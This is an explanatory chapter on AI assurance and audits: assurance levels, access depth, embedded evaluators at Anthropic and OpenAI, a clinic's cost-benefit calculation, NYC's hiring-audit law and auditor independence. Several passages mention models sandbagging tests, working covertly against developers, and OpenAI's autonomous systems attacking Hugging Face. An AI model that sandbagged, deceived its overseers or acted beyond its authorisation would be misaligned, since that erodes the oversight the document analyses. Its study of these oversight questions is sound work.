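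ICAEW describes two kinds of test that an assurance engagement on an AI system might include. Suppose a bank's credit model may be biased against women. In a test of detail, the assessor resubmits applications with only the gender reversed and sees whether the decisions change. In a test of control, the assessor reads records of how developers removed gender, and clues to it such as first names, from the training data. ICAEW advises assessors to concentrate on tests of control where tests of detail alone can't show whether a machine-learning system works. But even if the records are good, the model might still use another clue to gender, so the bank would need both kinds of test.

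### Rigour that grows with the consequences

Engineers in aviation and heavy industry use more than two levels and choose among them by how bad a failure would be. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, has five.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives to meet | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
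| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Suppose the clinic's guard had a single rule that marks a message urgent if it contains "chest pain" or "can't breathe". One message containing "chest pain" would run every statement. Level B would also require a message with neither phrase, and level A a third message containing only "can't breathe". Testers would learn little about a language model from this kind of coverage, because the model does almost the same arithmetic for every message. The scale therefore applies to AI better than the tests do.

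IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a safeguard that rarely has to act, the lowest level allows it to fail between one time in 10 and one in 100, and the highest between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The assessor's required independence also depends on the level: an independent person may be enough at the lowest, while the highest calls for an independent organisation.

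Both schemes depend on someone judging the consequences correctly. Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS as only "major", and an assessor who underrates a hazard like this has less reason to examine it closely.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. The levels grade confidence in an audit's findings, so an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are rough estimates.

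| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the systems' internals, safety documents, decision records and staff | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
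| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus hardware and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, which some other industries wouldn't call an audit, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, do some red-teaming and interview key staff about who reports to whom. They might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They can find abilities that standard tests bring out, basic safeguard failures, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they can miss abilities that take skill to elicit. Because they largely take the company's statements at face value, they can also miss anything it hides.

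AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, test its systems with the safeguards removed, and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also compare written policy with what staff say happens. They might report, for example, that they reproduced the company's test results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but it can't rule out problems in areas the auditors didn't sample. It also can't rule out a long-running cover-up, because the auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

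At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as the company makes them, monitor its models and computing use automatically, and can read relevant internal communications. They could conclude that they see every major training run and that there is no undisclosed run above an agreed size in the records of computing power. They would detect most concealment and corner-cutting, but a company that had compromised the monitoring or was using tampered hardware might still fool them.

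AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. They might conclude that hardware and cryptographic records confirm a company's compliance with limits on adapting models for dangerous uses, even allowing for the possibility that the company tried to cheat. They should detect fairly small hidden training runs, but can't be expected to detect completely new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

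Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The clinic is unlikely to spend $300,000 checking an assistant that it hopes is worth £130,000 a year. But it can still borrow the scale's most useful feature, which is that each level makes clear what the auditor has taken on trust.

### Black-, grey- and white-box access

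With black-box access, an assessor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the values it computes as it runs, and usually the ability to modify it. Grey-box access is anything in between. The boundaries are loose, since even AAL-1 includes the model's written reasoning and the scores it gives to possible next words.

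At the clinic, black-box testing might show that the model labels "sorry to bother you, my arm feels heavy" as routine. Grey-box access could reveal that "urgent" scored a close second, in which case a lower threshold would have caught the message. With white-box access, a specialist might retrain a copy on apologetic messages or look for the internal pattern that responds to politeness. The clinic can measure its miss rate without grey-box or white-box access, so an assessor should ask for the access needed to check a particular claim, rather than the most access available.

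Access to the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many risks depend on the procedures around the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it.

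Companies worry that auditors with deep access will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored laptops, in an environment where the company can't watch the tests and then train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in normal use.

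### Narrow and deep, or broad and shallow

Depth depends on time, access, breadth and how far the assessor relies on the company's word, and an assessment can score high on one and low on another. In *Audit / Assessment*, the Australian non-profit Gradient Institute describes the formats it offers. A "system risk snapshot" takes one to two weeks, during which assessors interview people and read the system's documents to find sources of ethical risk and check the system's intent and specification. A "system audit" takes four to six weeks and adds a technical examination of the design, its implementation and the evidence of how the system performs.

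The institute's "AI governance review" also takes four to six weeks, but it consists of workshops and documents about policy, oversight and accountability. It covers more of the organisation than the system audit but goes less deeply into any one system. A buyer couldn't tell the two apart by duration alone.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done both broad and narrow work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents (those that act against their developers' intentions) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but the assessment period for all four was one month.

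METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined essentially one question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. However deep the work was, someone worried about the security of Anthropic's servers would learn little from it.

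Reading unpublished documents can change a conclusion even without any testing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. With access to the private version and other internal data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

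### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading companies let outside assessors work on their premises under different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, so that evaluators could understand Anthropic's systems almost as well as the company does. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the main terms and notes that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks.

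A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Under the accountants' definition, Goodfire's work would be closer to consulting than to assurance, although it also plans to publish some findings.

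Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the OpenAI assessors, have described their terms in detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and evaluations |
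| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential or non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

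Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls far short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The criticism matters most for broad claims. Transluce may not need internal messages to judge the quality of a test, but an auditor checking whether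 staff follow safety rules under pressure would be badly hampered without them.

Anthropic's terms look better on access, but in its first published results, an assessment of its research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is broader than the categories it announced in October, possibly because the work had begun in August. Deep access can therefore give an assessor much more confidence than it gives the public, who still have to take the assessor's word for much of the reasoning.

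More access doesn't always produce a precise answer. After eleven weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could check. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

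### How the January forecasts turned out

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but called both uncertain and dependent on significant investment.

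By December 2026, the AAL-2 forecast looked about right on access and too optimistic on the rest. METR's exercise in February and March used internal models and non-public information at four companies. Its later work at Anthropic lasted months and included staff interviews, as AAL-2 requires, but covered one question rather than the company's safety practices in general. Methods were still not standard. OpenAI told NPR in November that embedded assessments had no agreed standards.

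Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 looks unlikely. It gives auditors authority to examine any system or decision, whereas OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to AAL-3, but that level also requires several auditing organisations, engagements lasting several years and continuous monitoring of computing power. The forecast period for AAL-4 has a year left, and in January Brundage and colleagues considered that level infeasible with existing technology.

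### What further analysis is worth to the clinic

The clinic's board can calculate how deep an assessment is worth paying for. Before it ran the guard on messages the model had missed, the assistant's expected net value was +£130,000 a year if the two components' failures were independent and −£110,000 if they overlapped. Suppose the board considered both cases equally likely.

If it launched at once, the expected value would be half of £130,000 minus half of £110,000, or £10,000. If it learned the truth first, it would launch only in the good case, which would be worth half of £130,000, or £65,000. Knowing the truth is therefore worth £55,000, and the board shouldn't pay more than that for analysis to guide one year's decision. In general, with *V* as the uncertain net value of launching and E as the expected value:

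value of knowing = E[max(*V*, 0)] − max(E[*V*], 0)

The zeros stand for not launching. The result depends on how unsure the board is.

| Chance that failures are independent | Expected value of launching now | Best decision without analysis | Most that analysis is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −£86,000 | Reject | £13,000 |
| 50% | +£10,000 | Launch | £55,000 |
| 90% | +£106,000 | Launch | £11,000 |

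Analysis is most useful when the decision is close, and no use when no possible result would change the decision. The board should also look for the quickest test that could distinguish the two cases. Running the guard on the model's 40 missed messages might take an hour. Testing it on another 1,000 ordinary urgent messages would take far longer and wouldn't measure the overlap between the guard's misses and the model's.

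The value of knowing the truth also depends on how long the analysis takes and how long the clinic is committed. If the analysis took three months of the year, the good case would bring in only £97,500, and knowing the truth would be worth at most £38,750. With a five-year contract that the clinic could not leave, knowing the truth would be worth £275,000, because a mistake would last five times as long. If the clinic could leave after learning from a year of records which case was true, the value would fall back to £55,000.

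The calculation is different for the supplier, which serves 500 clinics. If all of them faced the same uncertainty and the same answer applied everywhere, the knowledge would be worth up to £27.5 million a year to them together. A deep analysis of the model that no single clinic could justify might then be worth far more than it costs, leaving each clinic to check its own web form, guard and rota.

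### Where the calculation fails

The test would be worth £55,000 only if it were always right. If it identified the true case 80% of the time and the board launched only after a good result, the expected value would be £41,000, so the test would be worth £31,000. At 60% accuracy it would be worth £7,000. At 54% it would be worth nothing, because launching would still be slightly better than not launching, even after a bad result.

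The calculation also lets savings offset injuries, even permanent ones. If the board were 99% sure that the failures were independent, analysis would be worth only £1,100. But if the board were wrong, patients who use unusual wording could face a risk above HSE's limit for the public. When a risk could plausibly exceed such a limit, the board should investigate regardless of the calculated value, or add a safeguard that protects those patients whether or not the failures are independent.

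Unknown hazards are harder to deal with because the calculation covers only the cases somebody has listed. Neither of the board's two cases includes, for example, a web form that cuts off messages after 500 characters. An assessor who found that fault while testing the software might save the clinic far more than £55,000. Nobody can calculate the value of such a discovery in advance, so it makes sense to set aside a few days for open-ended testing even when every listed question seems settled.

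### From design review to component work

A clinic, or anyone else with a limited budget, could proceed as follows.

1. Carry out a design review and fix what it exposes. Months of work on the model would be a poor use of money while nobody opens the routine pile at weekends.
2. Write down the decision and the claim it depends on, such as "at most 15 urgent messages a year get past both components".
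3. List the questions that documents and interviews couldn't answer. For each, ask whether a plausible answer would change the decision or breach a limit on risk.
4. Start with the cheapest test that could settle the question, and ask for the access it needs.
5. Stop when no affordable test is likely to change the decision, and record what the assessor has taken on trust.

Some circumstances suggest from the start that a design review won't be enough. ICAEW's signs of high risk include a large volume of decisions, doubtful data, low accuracy, a model that is hard to explain and a high probability that mistakes will cause harm. The clinic has at least two of these, because it handles 200,000 messages a year and some of its patients may be having heart attacks.

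Particular findings then show which component to examine. The accountants' standard has a similar rule even for limited assurance, where a practitioner who suspects a material misstatement must keep working until they confirm it or judge it unlikely.

| Finding in the design review | Work it should trigger |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks the model's output in time to prevent harm | Measure its miss rate on a random sample of real messages |
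| Two safeguards may find the same inputs difficult | Run both on the same messages |
| The supplier can't explain where its training labels came from | Have nurses relabel a sample |
| The installed version may differ from the tested one | Run the same messages through both |
| People can gain by deceiving the system | Have someone who knows the guard's rules try to exploit them |

A supplier's refusal to provide information can also be a finding. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds access without adequate justification. The clinic could do the same by assuming a high miss rate until the supplier lets it test the model.

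A system may need deeper assessment again after launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing checks according to how fast each thing changes, with periodic reviews of governance, extra reviews after releases or incidents, and continuous monitoring of behaviour. Besides its morning check on a fixed set of messages, the clinic might add a yearly review of the nurses' procedures and a new overlap test whenever the supplier changes the model.

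## How well assurance works in practice

An assessment is useful only if it finds real problems and somebody acts on them, but there is little evidence about how often either happens. Kim and colleagues cite a review by Kuehnert and colleagues, which found that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Kim and colleagues therefore ran some early tests of their own framework.

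### Early tests of an assurance framework

Kim and colleagues set five requirements for an assurance process. It should examine both how people built a system and how the system turned out, and cover every stage of the work and everyone involved. It should give assessors clear instructions, recommend concrete improvements, and come with evidence that it works in practice.

Their framework has four parts. A responsibility table lists what each of six groups, from an organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, should do at each stage. An interview guide has questions for each group. A "maturity matrix" is used to grade the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for process and outcome. For instance, a clinic that never studied how its nurses already sort messages would get "lagging" for process. It would also get "lagging" for outcome if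 the nurses did the job better without the assistant. Finally, the assessor uses a report template to give the whole system one of four grades, including one for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge.

Two of the researchers tried the framework on real systems. The first system was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. They learned that leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

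The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Three successive teams had worked on it. The researchers interviewed seven people. One intended user wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing, but had no way to find out. The user also struggled with some of the interview questions and doubted that people seeking housing would understand them at all.

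The researchers also gave six practitioners a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. Most found the framework comprehensive and expected it to be easy to learn. One thought it was too general, and another said it suited general-purpose AI less well. A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

The problems the researchers found were important, but these tests can't show that the framework improves decisions. The firm had abandoned its tool before the assessment, and the researchers did not track whether the housing agency changed anything afterwards. They also didn't collect data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they barely tested the part of the framework that grades outcomes. They didn't compare the framework with a simpler method either, and a sceptical manager might have discovered that nobody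 wanted the document tool by talking to its intended users.

The numbers are also very small. Even if the two systems were a random sample, finding problems in both would not rule out a method that finds them in only about 22% of systems, because such a method would still find problems in both about 5% of the time. The researchers recruited the practitioners through professional contacts and referrals. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and say a true test of effectiveness would involve randomly assigning organisations to use the framework and following them over time.

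Their most useful practical recommendation is to assess a system while people are still deciding what problem it should solve, because mistakes are easier to correct then and the people who made the early decisions are still there to explain them.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried assurance on a much larger scale. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones.

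The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a low one.

For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how far scores are from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only 20 people, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing services, but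 readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

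The other 373 employers in the first study were not necessarily breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and some may not have used such tools. An outsider can't tell an employer with nothing to audit from one that is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The city has done little to find out. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, and three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

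The law also doesn't specify whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. If a tool ranks men and women equally but a manager rejects most of the women it recommends, an audit of the tool alone would miss the problem.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits conducted under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software to help employers comply, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

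New York's experience is good evidence that a mandate achieves little when employers decide whether it applies and nobody checks. It is much weaker evidence about whether audits reduce bias when employers do carry them out. Testing that would require comparing hiring before and after an audit, or at similar employers with and without one.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

A company that pays for its own assessment usually also chooses the assessor, and can choose a different one next year. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations that can easily become dependent on money from the companies they evaluate. This dependence matters even if nobody offers a bribe, because an assessor with only three clients has a strong financial reason to keep each one.

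Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on a randomly chosen group of factories. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Rechecking is also harder for AI systems, because judging them is less clear-cut than measuring smoke.

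A supplier that controls which assessments are published can distort the evidence even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a poor product has a 20% chance of passing a weak assessment. A supplier that commissions five independent assessments has a 67% chance of at least one pass, and could publish only that one. The clinic could guard against this by commissioning the assessment itself, or by requiring the supplier to disclose every assessment it has ordered. Redaction is a milder form of the same problem, and both Anthropic and OpenAI retain some power to redact what their outside assessors publish.

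Some evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of research organisations, has more than 100 signatories. It says that organisations working inside AI companies should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern these organisations, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. The letter calls for several organisations to examine each company and publish their disagreements.

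Critics think these conditions are too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping boards, shared donors and staff who move between the forum's members and AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's more detailed standard. Bak-Coleman says that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluator.

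Longer cooling-off periods and fuller disclosure could close some of these gaps. Dependence on future access is harder to fix, because evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with any company that decides whether they can return. But Bak-Coleman's evidence is about evaluators' motives and doesn't show that they have softened their findings. METR, one of the organisations he discusses, publicly concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

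### What internal audit can and can't replace

Internal auditors work for the organisation but not for the team they examine. They usually know the business better than outsiders do, and the organisation can more easily give them confidential records. They can also check more often. At the clinic, an employee could look through the weekend's messages every Monday, which would be expensive for an outside firm. Good internal audit can therefore replace much of an outsider's routine checking, and may catch problems sooner.

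But an internal auditor's report is weak evidence for people who already doubt the organisation, because its managers control the auditor's pay and career. Managers can also ignore the report. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff's concerns about cybersecurity went unheeded months before the company's systems attacked Hugging Face. An outside assessor would have helped only if they could take the concerns to somebody with the power to act, such as an independent board committee or a regulator.

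### Two proposals for reform

In September 2026, two American non-profits proposed ways to improve third-party assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, focuses on designing assessments to suit their purpose. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law as one that seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* adds that it is still hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know, or to predict how people will use a system.

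CDT (2025) recommended first deciding what an assessment is for, then choosing how independent and specific it needs to be. Assessors should disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. If New York had followed this advice with the aim of preventing unfair hiring, it might have required audits of the whole hiring decision.

One objection is that broad assessments are harder to enforce. Anyone can check whether an employer has published an impact ratio, but an assessor with a broad remit can avoid difficult questions. CDT accepts that specific requirements can motivate action, and wants them to complement broader inquiry. Another objection is that assessments tailored to different purposes are hard to compare. CDT's advice is sound, but an assessor still has financial reasons to please a client even when the assessment is well designed.

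The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* addresses those reasons by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so that AI companies couldn't choose their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The proposal's resemblance to the Gujarat experiment is a good reason to take it seriously.

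There are several objections to the plan:

- Companies with the most to hide might not opt in, unless customers, insurers or the law made it costly to stay out.
- The clearinghouse could come under political pressure. The Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to secure a meaningful role for them in overseeing private auditors.
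- An assigned auditor might not have the right expertise for a particular model, and companies may be reluctant to show their secrets to somebody they didn't choose.
- Accreditation requires agreement on what a competent auditor does, and the UK government has judged that it is too early for this.

The last objection applies less to neutral assignment, which could start with a short list of auditors whom both regulators and companies consider competent. Assigning auditors this way would still reduce the pressure on them to please a client while standards develop.

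The Federation says safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. But these bodies don't assess every company, and they often depend on companies for access.

### Certificates for management systems

A supplier may offer the clinic a certificate of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. Among other things, the organisation must assess risks and effects on people, monitor its performance, carry out internal audits and correct problems. Kim and colleagues class the standard as guidance mainly for internal use, but an outside body can certify that an organisation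 meets it.

Treating the certificate as proof that the assistant works would be an abstraction error, because it doesn't establish that any particular AI system is safe or accurate. A certifier might confirm that the clinic's supplier has a procedure for testing new models and check a sample of records to see whether staff followed it, but wouldn't normally run the model on patients' messages. A supplier that managed its work as the standard requires could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its model missed 10% of urgent messages.

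The clinic should also read the certificate's scope, because a certificate may cover only some of an organisation's activities. A certificate that covers the supplier's billing software but not its medical products is of little use to the clinic. Even a relevant certificate is only evidence about the supplier's processes, so the clinic still needs test results for the current version of the product.

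ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. The general standard prohibits certifiers from consulting on management systems. These rules make it harder for an unqualified firm to sell certificates after a brief document review. However, the certified organisation normally chooses and pays the certifier, and the certifier still examines the management system rather than the AI system.

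### The UK's attempt to build a market

The UK government published its roadmap in September 2025 because it thought the market for third-party assurance was promising but weak. More than 524 companies were selling AI assurance in the UK, employing an estimated 12,500 people and adding about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thought this could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI were reduced. Third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

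The UK government identified four barriers to AI assurance. The first was quality, because technical standards were still developing and none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation approved by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The second was skills, since assessors may need to understand machine learning, law and governance, and employers struggled to find people who did. The third was access to information, which companies often withheld to protect commercial secrets. The fourth was a shortage of places where researchers and companies could develop new methods together.

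The government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It preferred to start with individuals. It worried that certifying methods too early would suggest a consensus that didn't exist and make the methods harder to update. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, one well-known scheme took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

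Even certifying individual assessors would take time. The government planned a consortium that would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, defining the skills assessors need, and identifying the information they require. Professional certification or registration could follow. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

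This order makes sense, because an exam for assessors isn't much use until people agree what assessors should know. But a voluntary code doesn't give an assessor access to a reluctant company's records, and the roadmap put off deciding how to enforce good practice on access. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still described training and accreditation for AI auditors as nascent.

Another problem is that demand for independent assurance doesn't reflect its value, according to Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. This is to be expected if the buyer pays while much of the benefit goes to others. For example, if the clinic pays for a deep test of its supplier's model and shares the result, 499 other clinics benefit for free. Training more assessors wouldn't solve this, but a requirement set by law or by an insurer might.

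### The White House accord

The United States has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for the most capable models. Companies should have internal controls that monitor the models' abilities and alignment. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

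This arrangement gives both internal and external auditors a route to the board, which is a strength. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) write in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

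The original accord had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to the following dates, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) takes from a White House statement. SpaceX appears on the December list in place of xAI.

| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over its models' safety | 31 December 2026 |
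| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum in-house standards for those safeguards into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may also be in place a month before the minimum standards are. If the audit uses these internal standards as its criteria, each company will be judged by standards it wrote itself. A careful auditor would first assess whether the standards were suitable, and would say publicly if they weren't.

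The commitments don't specify the scope or depth of an audit. One company might hire an auditor to spend three weeks querying a single public model, while another might allow continuous monitoring of all its models, including those it uses only internally. These would be at opposite ends of the AI Assurance Levels, but both companies could say they had hired an external auditor. Even a thorough audit might show only that the existing controls work as intended, not that they are the right ones.

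Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and later judge them, or agree to a scope that leaves out major risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and independent reviews of their work, with accreditation where appropriate.

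Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from such rules. That is a reason for more caution about her remedies than about her diagnosis, which is similar to that of CDT and the Federation of American Scientists. She warns that costly requirements could exclude smaller developers. She also welcomes a new service that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Regular tests would cover some of what a management certificate leaves out, but they wouldn't change who chooses the assessor.
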